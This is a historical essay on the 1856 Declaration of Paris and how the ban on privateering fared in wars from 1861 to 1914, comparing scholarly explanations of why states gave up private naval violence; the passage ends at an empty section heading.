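The American secretary of state, William Marcy, immediately tried to make the wartime concessions permanent. In 1854 the United States signed a treaty with Russia that recognized the principle of "free ships, free goods" and did not restrict privateering. Other states could join by a simple declaration. Britain declined and persuaded other European governments to stay out. In 1855 Washington offered a new treaty to France alone, apparently to separate it from Britain.

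Britain and the United States were by then quarrelling over Central America and over British recruiting on American soil, and early in 1856 war between them seemed possible. This prospect led British ministers to consider granting neutral rights permanently if the Americans gave up privateers, according to Lemnitzer (2014), *'Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us'* ("Brother Jonathan" was a nickname for the United States). They told the French government, which turned the idea into a proposal for all the powers at the peace congress. Count Walewski, who had replaced Drouyn, presented it. Clarendon told the congress that Britain was ready "definitely to abandon her principle provided that privateering is abolished".

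Palmerston, now prime minister, accepted the bargain but worried about the precedent. On 13 April he wrote to Clarendon that a few states could not change the law of nations by declaring principles. That would take an agreement "much more general and much more formal". If Britain admitted otherwise, other governments might one day use the same method to impose rules that Britain hated. He therefore wanted the signatories to invite every other state to join and to record that the rules would not apply in their dealings with states that stayed out. He also had the draft preamble changed so that it did not condemn Britain's conduct in earlier wars.

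The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the final text. The four rules in the ICRC's *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* are:

1. "Privateering is, and remains, abolished."
2. Enemy goods on a neutral ship are safe from capture, except contraband.
3. Neutral goods on an enemy ship are safe from capture, except contraband.
4. A blockade is binding only if the blockading force is strong enough to really prevent access to the enemy's coast.

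On 28 April, Clarendon laid the treaty papers before the House of Lords and mentioned a declaration on maritime law. Lord Brougham asked, "To do away with privateering?" and Clarendon said yes, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The government had not asked Parliament to approve the Declaration before signing it.

The table shows what each side gained or gave up. The American column shows what the United States would have gained or lost by joining.

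| Rule | Britain | France | Smaller naval powers | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No privateers | Gained safety for the largest merchant fleet; lost a weapon it no longer needed | Lost an old weapon against British trade | Lost a cheap substitute for a navy; gained safety from privateers when neutral | Lost its main weapon against Britain |
| 2. Enemy goods safe on neutral ships | Lost the right to seize them | Gained neutral carriers in a war with Britain | Gained a secure wartime carrying trade | Gained what it had sought since 1776 |
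| 3. Neutral goods safe on enemy ships | Gave up nothing, since it already spared them | Lost the right to confiscate them | Gained safety for their cargoes | Gained safety for its cargoes |
| 4. Effective blockades only | Lost a little freedom to blockade with cruising squadrons | Gained some protection from British blockades | Gained an argument against paper blockades | Gained little, since it thought this was already the law |

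Britain gave up less under the first rule than its history of privateering suggests. After Trafalgar, its navy could blockade an enemy's ports, which damaged trade more than privateers did. Yeneroğlu and Budak also cite the historian Paul Kennedy's point that Britain had conquered many of the colonies whose trade its privateers used to attack. Ceylon, Mauritius, the Cape and Trinidad were British by 1856, so British privateers would have found fewer enemy ships sailing between them and Europe.

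The second rule was Britain's real concession. Critics such as Piggott considered it a disaster because neutrals could again bring France supplies in wartime. But the delegates had not defined contraband, so a belligerent with a strong navy could expand its own list. Britain did this in the First World War, until the list covered almost every commodity except ostrich feathers. The fourth rule was even vaguer. Marcy complained that nobody had disputed the principle, only how many ships made a blockade effective. British courts could keep using the definition in an Anglo-Russian treaty of 1801, which required the blockading ships to be stationary *or* sufficiently near, although the Armed Neutrality had wanted to require both.

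### How the treaty worked

Until then, states had usually changed maritime law through treaties between two countries, or by following a practice for so long that lawyers treated it as binding. The powers in Paris instead wrote rules for all states and invited those that had not negotiated the treaty to join it. Lemnitzer's article *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) describes the Declaration as the first multilateral law-making treaty. This is fair if it means the first to succeed, but two years earlier Marcy's treaty with Russia had offered other states the chance to join by simple declaration. Palmerston expressly denied that the Declaration changed the law of nations.

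States had to accept all four rules or none. In a separate protocol, the signatories promised not to make any agreement on neutral rights in wartime that did not rest on all four. This hurt the United States in particular, because Marcy had hoped to secure neutral rights through a series of treaties while keeping his country's privateers, and after April 1856 no signatory could make such a treaty with him.

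The rules bound members only in their dealings with one another. France and Austria, both members, could not commission privateers in a war against each other, but both sides could in a war between Britain and the United States, which had not joined. During the Franco-Austrian war of 1859, France announced that it would still confiscate the goods of non-member neutrals found on enemy ships. In 1860, however, as Britain prepared to fight China alongside France, it issued an order applying the rules even though China had not joined.

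The states that joined the Declaration in 1856 promised not to commission privateers, and so limited their own power to decide who could fight for them. They did not create a new crime for individual sailors. Clarendon's 1854 proposal would have treated a privateer as a pirate whatever commission he carried, but under the Declaration a captain with a valid commission from a state outside the agreement was still a lawful combatant.

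It was unclear whether this limit would survive a war. In 1862 Sir George Cornewall Lewis, the British war secretary, told the Commons that war ends treaties between the states fighting it. If Britain went to war with France, he said, only honour would bind it to observe the Declaration towards France, although its duties to neutrals would remain. On that view, the ban on privateers would lapse at the only time it mattered. Sir Stafford Northcote and John Bright, who agreed on little else, both attacked him for this, arguing that a treaty made for wartime has to survive the outbreak of war, or nobody would have a reason to make one. Piggott thought they were clearly right, and their argument is persuasive.

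### Why closed ports mattered

A privateer needed ports as much as a commission, because he had to get each prize into harbour before he could sell her. An American privateer who took a British ship in the English Channel would ideally have sent her into a French or Dutch port. If those ports were closed to him, his prize crew had to sail her across the Atlantic, which gave the Royal Navy several weeks to recapture her. If he burned her instead, he earned nothing.

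Neutral governments could therefore ruin the business of privateers from states that had never joined the Declaration. The 2013 article credits the Declaration with closing most of the world's ports to privateers and so ending privateering. But the four rules do not mention ports, and Sweden and Denmark had announced their closures in January 1854, more than two years before the Declaration. Other neutrals followed during the war, some under gentle British pressure. The Declaration gave these governments a reason to make a wartime policy permanent, because a state that had given up its own privateers did not want a rival's privateers selling prizes in its harbours.

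Privateering depended on open ports because the private investors who paid for it needed prizes they could sell. Closing the ports would not have stopped a state that wanted to destroy enemy trade whatever the expense, because it could pay crews to sink ships, as it paid its navy.

### Who joined

By March 1858, 42 of the 46 states invited had accepted the declaration. Yeneroğlu and Budak give the same number but date it to the end of 1856, which suggests that nearly all the accessions came within the first months. They put the eventual membership at 55, while *Paris Declaration, 1856*, on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, lists 65 parties. The difference may come from how each source counts states that later merged or broke up.

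The members sacrificed less than the totals suggest. At least fifteen of them, including Switzerland, Bavaria, Württemberg and several small German duchies, had no coast and gave up a right they could hardly have used. The accessions of Denmark, Sweden–Norway, the Netherlands, Portugal, Brazil, Chile and the trading cities of Hamburg and Bremen mattered much more. These states had ships, and some of them might have wanted privateers in a war with a stronger navy. Yeneroğlu and Budak conclude that such states valued secure trade as neutrals more than a weapon for wars they hoped to avoid.

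Spain and Mexico accepted the three rules on neutral trade and blockades but refused to give up privateering. The signatories had said that the rules were indivisible, so partial acceptance did not make either state a party, though both later joined in full. Piggott lists several states, among them Honduras, El Salvador, Hawaii and Siam, that adhered indirectly through treaties with France or Italy. Of the states that stayed out, only the United States had a merchant fleet large enough to threaten British trade.

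### Marcy's counter-offer

Washington first urged other governments not to sign. In July 1856 Marcy sent the French minister in Washington a reply offering to accept the Declaration and give up privateering if the other powers made all private property at sea, except contraband, immune from capture. Merchant ships and their cargoes would then be safe from both privateers and warships. This proposal became known as the Marcy amendment.

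Marcy asked his readers to imagine a war between two countries with equally large merchant fleets spread across the world but very unequal navies. The stronger navy could protect its own country's merchant ships and drive the enemy's from the sea. The weaker country could respond only by commissioning merchant ships as privateers to attack the stronger country's trade. If both countries gave up privateers but their navies could still capture merchant ships, the weaker country would lose its only way to respond, while the stronger would lose almost nothing. Marcy named neither country, but readers could tell that the stronger one was Britain.

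A government could avoid this problem by building a larger navy. Marcy replied that large permanent forces were expensive and "dangerous to civil liberty", and that the United States would not change its naval policy just because European states had changed the law. He also denied that nations had ever challenged the right to use privateers as they had challenged Britain's treatment of neutrals. They had complained about privateers' conduct but had rarely disputed a state's right to employ them.

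The argument about unequal navies is strong. An owner lost his ship and cargo whether a privateer or a public warship captured them, and naval sailors often received a share of the prize money too. Privateers were harder to control and more likely to harass neutrals, which justified regulating them but did not justify letting navies seize private goods. Marcy's offer was also good diplomacy. If he had simply refused the Declaration, the United States would have looked like the last defender of legalized plunder. Because he made the offer, Britain had to explain why it opposed a more generous rule.

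The offer won wide support. Hattendorf (2015), reviewing Lemnitzer's *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, describes how merchants in Bremen took up the cause and nearly isolated Britain. Even Palmerston seemed persuaded. The Spectator (1919) recalled that he spoke at Liverpool in 1856 in favor of exempting private property at sea. By 1862 he was arguing against it in the Commons.

British naval power is the usual explanation for the amendment's failure. Immunity would have benefited Britain's merchants more than any other country's, but it would have stopped the navy from ruining an enemy's trade, Britain's main way of hurting a continental state without landing an army. According to Yeneroğlu and Budak, Lemnitzer concluded from the archives that the British cabinet would have refused the amendment.

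But Britain never had to refuse, because the Americans suspended the talks themselves. Buchanan, who became president in March 1857, would not give up privateers on any terms until the American fleet matched Britain's. Yet he had suggested Marcy's idea to Clarendon in 1854, perhaps mainly to deflect the British proposal on piracy. A later administration returned to the idea, and it remained official American policy until the Hague conference of 1907, according to Lemnitzer's chapter *'That Moral League of Nations Against the United States'* (2014). In 1861 Washington even tried to join the Declaration without the amendment, when it faced enemy privateers itself.

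### Design or compromise?

In *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014), Lemnitzer calls the Declaration an "aggressive and successful British move" against the main weapon the United States would have used in a war with Britain. He argues that British ministers meant to get the rest of the world to accept the new rules, isolate the Americans and then force them to accept too. But Yeneroğlu and Budak point out that the Declaration was also a compromise between Britain and France. The French saw a chance to make the rule of "free ships, free goods" permanent, and the British would agree only if privateering ended.

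The records of the cabinet's discussion support Lemnitzer. Yeneroğlu and Budak, citing Lemnitzer's research, report that ministers talked mainly about how the United States would react. They were almost sure it would refuse at first, but expected isolation to change its mind. The protocol on indivisibility also fits Lemnitzer's account, since it ruled out the separate treaties Marcy wanted. Privateers were a greater danger to Britain than their absence from European wars after 1815 suggests. The American merchant fleet was by then the second largest in the world, and Marcy's government was considering subsidies for merchant ships that it could convert for war. Most British merchant ships still relied on sails and could not have outrun an armed steamer.

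Privateering could frighten a government that depended on trade even if it did not decide wars. Yeneroğlu and Budak cite an estimate that British merchants lost only 2.5 per cent of their fleet to capture between 1793 and 1815, and another that three-fifths of American privateering voyages in the War of 1812 took nothing. These figures support the objection that privateers had never hurt Britain badly enough to justify such a plan. But ministers in 1856 were thinking about the next war rather than average losses in earlier ones, and they remembered how merchants had protested in 1812.

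The terms of the Declaration are a bigger problem for Lemnitzer's view that it was a trap for the United States. The rules bound only members, so the United States could still use privateers against Britain as long as it stayed out. Britain, however, had already made its concession to everyone else. If the two countries had gone to war in 1857, American merchants could have shipped their goods in French or Dutch vessels, and Britain would have had to let most of those goods pass. Lewis admitted in 1862 that Britain would still owe its duties to France and Russia in a war with the United States. One cabinet member had warned his colleagues to get American consent before signing, but they ignored him.

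Those terms make more sense as a compromise. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, but it could not abolish privateering alone. Clarendon tried in 1854 to have privateers treated as pirates and failed. Two years later he secured abolition by offering France and the smaller powers a concession they had wanted for generations, and France drafted the proposal. Yet Britain had more influence than the other parties. Governments that received Marcy's treaty of 1854 asked London for advice and then declined to join, and far more states accepted the British and French package than had ever accepted an American one.

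The two accounts answer different questions. Lemnitzer is persuasive about why Britain wanted the first rule, and the need for a compromise, which he acknowledges by calling the Declaration a package deal, explains why Britain had to accept the second in return. Neither account depends on the claim that Britain succeeded against the United States in 1856. The Americans neither joined nor gave up their right to privateers, and Britain could only hope that closed ports would make the right too unprofitable to use. Some British politicians still regretted the bargain nearly twenty years later. In April 1875 a Conservative member brought a resolution on the Declaration before the Commons, which disposed of it by 261 votes to 36. In *General Schenck to Mr. Fish* (1875), the American minister in London warned Washington that the vote did not reflect how divided Parliament was.

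## How the ban held in war, 1861 to 1914

The first serious test of the Declaration of Paris came in the United States, which had refused to join it. On 17 April 1861, five days after the American Civil War began, Jefferson Davis, president of the Confederacy formed by the seceding Southern states, invited shipowners to apply for letters of marque. The Confederacy had almost no navy and the North had a very large merchant fleet, so Davis was in much the position Marcy had described in 1856. Two days later President Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of Southern ports. He also warned that the United States would treat anyone who attacked its ships under Davis's authority as a pirate, and the penalty for piracy was death.

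### The trial of the *Savannah*'s crew

The Confederate Congress formally authorized privateering on 6 May. According to HistoryNet, one of the first commissions went twelve days later to Thomas Harrison Baker of Charleston for the *Savannah*, a 68-foot former pilot boat with one gun. Baker sailed on 2 June. The next day he captured the *Joseph*, a Northern brig carrying sugar, and a US Navy brig captured him later that day. The indictment, printed in Warburton's *Trial of the Officers and Crew of the Privateer Savannah* (1862), valued the *Joseph* and her cargo at $28,500.

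Twelve of the crew stood trial in New York that October, and a thirteenth testified for the prosecution. Prosecutors relied on two laws. An act of 1790 made it piracy for an American citizen to attack American ships at sea under a foreign commission or "on pretence of authority from any person". It covered only four of the defendants, because the other eight were foreigners. An act of 1820 covered all twelve, because it made robbery at sea piracy regardless of who committed it.

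Justice Samuel Nelson of the Supreme Court, who presided, told the jury that under the law of nations a pirate attacks the ships of every country. The *Savannah*'s men had meant to attack only one country's ships, so the prosecution would have struggled to convict them on that definition. But Congress had created its own offence in 1820, which required the jury to find only that the men had taken property by force or fear for gain.

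A commission from a state at war would have been a good defence to this charge, even in the enemy's courts. But Nelson said that judges could not decide whether the Confederacy was a state and had to follow the president and Congress, who had not recognized it. The men's lives therefore depended on whether Davis had the authority to license them.

After less than three hours the jurors came back, and one of them asked whether it mattered if the government had recognized a civil war, or if the men had not intended to rob anyone. Nelson repeated his instructions. The jury still could not agree, and the court discharged it on 31 October.

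The juror had noticed an inconsistency. Lincoln had called Southern privateers pirates in the same document that proclaimed a blockade, which is an act of war. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld the blockade, over Nelson's dissent, on the ground that a civil war had existed from the start.

Others had already attacked the policy. The Earl of Derby, who had denounced the hiring of foreign soldiers in 1854, told the House of Lords that "privateering was not piracy" and that no country could make it so by its own law. According to Emerging Civil War's *Piracy and Privateering in the Civil War* (2024), England had a law like the American one during the Revolution but chose not to enforce it against the American rebels. The New York judge Charles Daly, in a letter quoted by the Library of Congress (2020), pointed out that privateers gave security for their conduct and fought only their own government's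 enemy. He thought both sides had to treat and exchange prisoners humanely or return to "the barbarism of the middle ages".

The threat of retaliation probably did more than these arguments. Davis had warned Lincoln in July that he would treat Union prisoners as the North treated the *Savannah*'s crew. In November, after a Philadelphia jury had convicted another privateersman, William Smith, the Confederates drew lots among their captured officers. They held fourteen as hostages, one for Smith and thirteen for the *Savannah*'s men. (*Trial of William Smith*, a short online account, has fourteen privateersmen receiving death sentences in Smith's case. That is too many for the small crew aboard his prize, and the number may come from the hostages.)

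In February 1862 Washington reclassified the privateersmen as prisoners of war. According to a note in *Series II Volume III- Serial 116* of the war's official records, the Union formally agreed with the Confederacy to treat such men as regular combatants, and later exchanged the *Savannah*'s crew. Lincoln's attempt to make privateers pirates by proclamation had failed, as had Clarendon's attempt to do so by treaty in 1854.

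### Seward's offer to join

Secretary of State William Seward tried to use the Declaration against the South. On 24 April 1861 he told American ministers in eight countries to offer to join it, without Marcy's amendment if necessary. He later explained that the promise would bind "disloyal" citizens as well as loyal ones. If other governments accepted this, Davis's commissions would be worthless and the Declaration's members would have to treat Southern privateers as criminals.

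Britain and France did not want to do so. In May, before they knew of Seward's offer, they decided to stay neutral and treat both sides as belligerents. Lord Russell, the British foreign secretary, wanted to ask both North and South to give up privateering. His French counterpart, Édouard Thouvenel, warned that the two governments would be in serious trouble if the North agreed and the South refused. They therefore asked both sides only to respect neutral trade. The Confederates agreed to the Declaration's other three rules but kept their privateers.

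By the end of July, Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, and Russell were ready to sign a convention that simply repeated the four rules. But on 19 August Russell said he would attach a statement that Britain was undertaking nothing that had any bearing "on the internal differences now prevailing in the United States". France wanted the same reservation. Adams refused to sign with the reservation attached, and Seward let the matter drop.

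Russell gave his reasons on 28 August. Britain had recognized the South as a belligerent, and a belligerent outside the Declaration could lawfully commission privateers. Washington denied that the South was a belligerent. If Britain signed without a reservation, Washington could demand that Britain treat Southern privateers as pirates, then accuse it of bad faith when it refused.

*The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* compares three earlier explanations of the episode. Henry Adams, the minister's son, accused Russell of deceit and thought Britain wanted to keep open its old right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships. Seward's biographer Frederic Bancroft thought Seward had set a trap. Henry's brother, the younger Charles Francis Adams, eventually decided that Seward wanted an excuse for a foreign war that would reunite the country. This theory is hard to believe, because Seward made the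 offer to nearly every maritime power in Europe before he knew how any of them would respond to the war. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* concludes that he mainly wanted Europe to withdraw its recognition of the South as a belligerent.

Seward does not seem to have thought much about giving up American privateers for good. He obtained a convention with Russia in August but never sent it to the Senate. The Russian minister, Eduard von Stoeckl, later asked whether the United States would use privateers in a war with Britain and France. Seward said this was "a matter of course". Stoeckl reminded him that under the convention Russia would treat American privateers as pirates in the northern Pacific. According to a German diplomat, Seward exclaimed, "I never thought of that."

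Russell's refusal was consistent with the Declaration, which applied only between members. But it showed that the first rule had little force against a new government that was fighting for independence and had never signed the Declaration.

### Closed ports and the *Alabama*

Neutral port restrictions hurt Confederate privateers more than the negotiations did. On 1 June 1861 Britain barred both sides from bringing prizes into its ports, and other neutrals imposed similar limits. Northern captors could still use their own ports, but Southern captors had to get their prizes home through the blockade. Confederate envoys in London complained that the order favoured Washington. No Southern privateer entered a British port during the war, and none was fitted out in a foreign port.

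Several Confederate privateers did well in the first summer of the war, but the business soon faded. The ban on bringing prizes into neutral ports and the Union blockade both contributed, and their effects are hard to separate because each made the other more damaging. A privateer could have sold his captures in the Bahamas if neutral ports had been open to them, or in Charleston if there had been no blockade. Owners of fast ships could also make more money carrying cotton out through the blockade and bringing weapons in.

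The Confederate government then attacked Northern trade with its own warships. Its agent in Europe, James Bulloch, bought cruisers for the Confederate navy, which had naval officers and paid crews. Their captains did not need to sell the ships they captured, so they could burn them. The most destructive cruiser was the *Alabama*, which left Liverpool in July 1862 and took more than sixty vessels before a Union warship sank her off Cherbourg two years later.

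Emerging Civil War's *This Great Contest Afloat Notes* (2026) quotes Bulloch's claim that a few cruisers "well-nigh drove the American commercial flag from the high seas". He had bought the ships and had reason to praise them, but he was not far wrong. Many Northern owners sold their vessels to foreigners or registered them abroad to escape capture and high insurance. The Center for Maritime Strategy points out that the British government, not the shipbuilders, later paid for the damage, an important precedent for holding states responsible for what leaves their ports.

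Northern merchants therefore gained very little from the disappearance of Southern privateers. Marcy had objected that a ban on privateers would leave merchant ships exposed to navies, and the *Alabama*'s attacks proved him right, although the ship belonged to the weaker navy.

The North also considered using privateers. In March 1863 Congress authorized Lincoln to issue letters of marque. The *Diary of Gideon Welles*, kept by Lincoln's navy secretary, records a cabinet discussion on 10 March at which the idea had more support than Welles expected. He found that Seward's proposed regulations were copied from the laws of 1812 and 1813.

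Lincoln never issued any letters of marque. The Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 2)* (2025) explains that the North's strategy was blockade, which a coordinated navy could carry out better than independent captains. The naval historian Michael Crawford (2015) sees the law authorizing the letters as a threat to British trade with the South, meant to make Britain stop building Confederate warships. The two explanations are compatible. The South had few merchant ships left to capture, so Northern privateers would have lived mainly by stopping neutral ships, most of them British. Threatening to do this was a useful way to put pressure on Britain, but actually doing it would have been dangerous.

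### Chile, Prussia and Spain

Chile had joined the Declaration, but Spain had not, so the ban did not apply when they went to war in September 1865. Chile had a tiny navy and a Spanish squadron was blockading its ports, so it authorized privateers and sent agents to the United States to look for ships. American officials seized one steamer, the *Meteor*, in New York on suspicion that she was meant for Chile. The privateers seem to have achieved almost nothing. Chile's best-known success at sea was the capture of a Spanish gunboat by a naval corvette, the *Esmeralda*. Spain did not need privateers against an enemy with so little shipping. Chile's case is more informative, because it was legally free to use privateers and had a strong motive to do so, but could not easily find ships or ports for them.

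France and Prussia had both joined the ban on privateering when they went to war in July 1870. Prussia was much weaker at sea, and its king invited German shipowners to lend their vessels to a volunteer navy. The owners would recruit the crews, who would join the navy for the length of the war, wear its uniform and obey its discipline. Ships that destroyed French warships would earn large bounties.

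France complained to London that the volunteer navy was privateering under another name. The British government's lawyers thought the differences were real, and Britain declined to object. No ship of the volunteer navy went to sea. The private owners and the bounties did resemble privateering, but the British lawyers had the better argument. The regular navy would have commanded the ships, and since the bounties were for warships, the crews would have had no reason to chase merchant ships, as privateers did.

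Neither Spain nor the United States had joined the Declaration when they went to war in April 1898. President William McKinley announced that his government would not use privateers and would follow the Declaration's rules. Spain reserved the right to issue letters of marque, but said that for the present it would form a force of auxiliary cruisers from its merchant fleet, under naval control. The US Navy also armed fast passenger liners and put its own officers in command.

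Spain's restraint is the more surprising of the two, because it was about to fight a stronger navy and had refused for forty years to give up privateers for just such a war. But most of the world's ports would have been closed to a Spanish privateer's prizes, and Spain badly wanted the sympathy of the European powers. It could also get armed merchant ships without commissioning privateers. By reserving its right to commission them, Spain kept the threat without giving anything up.

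### What made a merchant ship a warship

After 1870 governments generally accepted that a navy could take over merchant ships in wartime, but they had not agreed how to tell such a ship from a privateer. In 1907 the Second Hague Peace Conference adopted a convention that set six conditions for these ships. The table compares the conditions, as given in lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships* (1907), with the older practice of privateering.

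| Article | Converted merchant ship | Privateer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Under the state's direct authority, immediate control and responsibility | Owners planned the cruise; the state issued instructions and held a bond |
| 2. Marks | Must carry the outward marks of her country's warships | Relied on her commission to prove her status |
| 3. Commander | In state service, with his name on the list of naval officers | Chosen by the owners |
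| 4. Crew | Under military discipline | Hired by the owners, usually for shares of the prizes |
| 5. Conduct | Must obey the laws of war | Had the same duty |
| 6. Notice | State must add her to its list of warships as soon as possible | Needed no place on the navy's list |

Article 1 distinguishes converted ships from privateers most clearly. A government could blame a privateer's crimes on a greedy captain and keep his bond, but it had to answer for a converted ship as it would for any other warship. Article 5 hardly distinguishes the two.

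The convention does not specify who must own the ship or whether her crew may receive prize money. In Thomson's terms, the state had to make the decisions and allocate the force by command, but the ship could still be privately owned. A shipping company could rent a liner to the navy, as American owners had in 1898, but it could no longer send her out to fight on its own account.

The delegates could not agree on whether a merchant ship could be converted into a warship on the high seas. The question mattered because in 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, two Russian steamers had passed through the Turkish straits as merchant vessels and then stopped neutral ships in the Red Sea as cruisers. The delegates also failed to settle whether a converted ship could become a merchant ship again before the war ended. Under Article 7, the convention applied only if every belligerent in the war had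 joined it.

The conference also brought two of the remaining holdouts from 1856 into the Declaration, Spain in 1908 and Mexico in 1909. A few small states, including Venezuela, appear never to have joined. The United States was the only major naval power that never joined, and it also refused the 1907 convention.

### Why the United States stopped and why it would not say so

The United States last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812. According to Nicholas Parrillo's *The De-Privatization of American Warfare* (2007), it gave them up in practice because its navy and strategy changed. Privateers had long substituted for a large navy, but from the 1880s Congress paid for a fleet of modern steel warships, so naval officers began planning to defeat an enemy's battle fleet rather than raid his trade. Lightly armed merchant ships could not help them do that.

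The same change affected naval officers' earnings. Navy crews could still win prize money in 1898, and Congress had long used this to justify paying them less than soldiers. In 1899 Congress abolished prize money and made naval pay roughly equal to the army's. According to Crawford, Parrillo thinks the new strategy may have been decisive, because officers who expected to fight battleships had less to gain from prizes. The Constitution still allowed Congress to grant letters of marque, but Congress had little reason to do so.

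Parrillo's explanation works best for the years after 1883. It can't explain why Lincoln held back from privateering twenty years earlier, though the large wartime navy of the 1860s had some of the same effect. American officials were unwilling to renounce privateering by treaty even when they had a large navy.

Crawford tries to explain that delay. Washington still insisted on Marcy's condition, that private property at sea be immune from capture. Italy accepted it in an 1871 treaty, but the great naval powers did not. By 1900 the original military reason for holding out had weakened, since the American merchant fleet had shrunk and the navy had grown. The naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan argued that a policy suited to a weak country no longer suited a strong one. He lobbied hard before the 1907 conference for the right to seize enemy merchant ships.

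The US government kept its old position. Crawford thinks this was largely because it did not want to look inconsistent. At The Hague its delegate Joseph Choate argued that no great navy could spare its expensive warships for "the paltry pursuit of merchantmen". Twenty-one of the 44 states present voted for the American proposal and eleven voted against it, including Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Without those four the promise would have been worth little, so the American delegates would not accept the convention on converted ships. Within ten years Germany was using submarines against merchantmen, which proved Choate wrong about their importance as targets.

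On Crawford's account, the American condition finally disappeared on 7 December 1941, when the navy received orders to attack all Japanese shipping without restriction. A government that was sinking merchant ships on sight could no longer hold out for their immunity. (According to a popular story, it also issued a letter of marque to a Goodyear airship in 1942, but *The Legend of the Privateer Airship and the Currents that Lifted It* finds that there were no such letters in the Second World War.)

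In 1955 an American naval manual adopted the Hague definition of a warship, which excludes privateers. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas used a similar definition, and the United States ratified it in 1961. Hardly anyone noticed that this affected a policy dating from the 1790s.

Crawford concludes that the United States had in effect accepted that privateering was illegal. The Congressional Research Service says the country never renounced the legal right, but adds that later developments cast doubt on whether privateering is still lawful. The two positions are close. The 1958 convention defines a warship but contains no promise about letters of marque, so Crawford relies on implication, as he admits. But an American privateer would not meet the definition, and other states would have little reason to treat it as a warship. Congress could still pass a law authorizing one, and American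 courts could enforce that law even if it broke a treaty.

### Obedience or loss of usefulness

The main naval tests before 1914 are more varied than a simple story of compliance would suggest.

| War | Did the ban apply between the two sides? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| American Civil War, 1861–65 | No | South used privateers, then naval cruisers; North authorized privateers but used none |
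| Chile and Spain, 1865–66 | No | Chile authorized privateers, with little result; Spain used none |
| France and Prussia, 1870–71 | Yes | Prussia planned a volunteer navy that never sailed |
| Spain and the United States, 1898 | No | Both armed merchant ships under naval command |
| Russia and Japan, 1904–05 | Yes | Russia raided with converted merchant ships |

The treaty did not apply in three of the five wars, so a state that refrained from privateering in them was not strictly obeying it. The other two wars are better evidence for the rule. Prussia in 1870 and Russia in 1904 were both weaker at sea than their enemies and wanted to use merchant ships. Both put the ships under naval command, which suggests that the ban at least affected how they used them. Neither case is a strong test, however, because a navy that could take over the ships it wanted had little to gain by leaving them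 in private hands.

Privateering's loss of usefulness explains more of the record, but new technology caused only part of that loss. Armed merchantmen could not fight steel battleships, as Choate and others said, but they could still catch other merchantmen, and navies wanted fast liners for that purpose in 1898 and 1904. Privateers also found it harder to make a profit once neutral ports had closed to prizes. To the extent that the Declaration kept those ports closed, it also restrained states that had never accepted it.

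When war came in 1914, Germany armed the liner *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse*, once the fastest passenger ship on the Atlantic, and sent it to attack British trade. It would have made an excellent privateer, but it sailed under a naval captain and sank the ships it captured rather than selling them for profit.

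## Why states gave up private violence: the explanations compared

Most explanations of why states gave up private violence account for either its disuse or the ban on it, and they conflict less when the two are treated separately. Private force can fall into disuse because it stops being profitable or useful, and governments can also promise never to license it again. In 1914, for example, no German shipowner could lawfully have sent the liner *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* out to take prizes on his own account, and probably none would have wanted to.

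### Private force as a problem between governments

Thomson's explanation starts with rulers who wanted more wealth and power than they could pay for. They let merchants and soldiers fight at their own expense, which gave weapons and legal powers to people the rulers could not control, some of whom turned on their own state. In 1741 the Royal Navy sent two ships to search for the Northwest Passage and pressed the Hudson's Bay Company to house their crews for the winter. When the ships arrived, the company's local manager fired a volley across their bows. In India, the East India Company demanded territory that the king's forces had captured. The officers there refused, so the company threatened to stop feeding their troops, and the government gave in.

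Rulers tolerated much of this. In Thomson's account, they acted mainly when private force drew them into disputes with other rulers. Her best example is from 1793, when Britain and France were at war and the French minister to the United States began recruiting American citizens in Charleston as privateers against British shipping. After Britain protested, Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, told France that granting military commissions on American soil infringed American sovereignty, especially when the commissions went to Americans. He promised Britain that the practice would stop and accepted that the United States should pay for three ships the privateers had already taken.

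The government then had to control its own citizens. It prosecuted Gideon Henfield for serving on a French privateer. Two Supreme Court justices and a federal judge held that his acts were punishable, but the jury acquitted him, and the popular press applauded. President Washington was worried enough to consider calling a special session of Congress. The Neutrality Act of 1794 gave the government the legal basis it had lacked for such prosecutions.

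Here a foreign government demanded control and the American public resisted it. Thomson thinks the same was broadly true elsewhere. Foreign complaints gave a government a reason to claim new authority over its people and a respectable excuse for doing so.

States dealt with each practice separately and by different methods. They abolished privateering by treaty and restricted foreign military service through national laws. They never formally banned chartered companies, which went bankrupt, merged, lost their charters or became ordinary businesses. Thomson concludes that the general monopoly on external violence resulted from several solutions to particular quarrels, without anyone having planned it.

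This is the most convincing part of her argument. When Britain gave up privateers in 1856, a company still governed India on its behalf, and in the 1880s Britain chartered new companies to rule parts of Africa. A government trying to monopolize external violence would be unlikely to have relied on companies in this way.

Thomson is less convincing about the timing of the change. She argues that by about 1800 states had dropped most of their claims to own parts of the high seas, which left it unclear who should answer for violence there. She adds that republican government raised the question of what citizens could do abroad, because a state that claimed to draw its authority from its citizens could not disown their raids as easily as a king could dismiss a subject's raid as a private matter. As evidence, she says that the solutions came from legalistic states such as the United States, Switzerland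 and Britain, not from bureaucratic ones such as France, Spain and Prussia.

Her own list of laws against foreign service does not show this pattern. Austria, Denmark and France passed theirs in 1803 and 1804, about half a century before Switzerland. A French minister presented the proposal that became the Declaration of Paris. Most of the states that accepted it were monarchies, and the United States, the largest republic in the world, refused. The republican argument fits the United States in 1794 much better than Europe in 1856.

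Thomson also says that power did not decide the outcome and that no dominant state made the rules. Yet she writes that protests against privateering led only to tighter regulation until Britain, the greatest naval and commercial power, came to see it as a problem. Lemnitzer's account of British policy towards the United States makes power even harder to leave out of the explanation. It would be safer to claim only that abolition probably required Britain's support, though Britain could not achieve it alone.

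The largest gap in Thomson's account, which she admits in her conclusion, is that she does not explain how states overcame opposition at home, although every form of private force had rich and powerful supporters. This matters because she argues that governments acted against the wishes of their own people. If the investors in privateering were so influential, they should have resisted more in 1856. One reason they did not in Britain is that most had already left the business.

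### Merchants with better uses for their money

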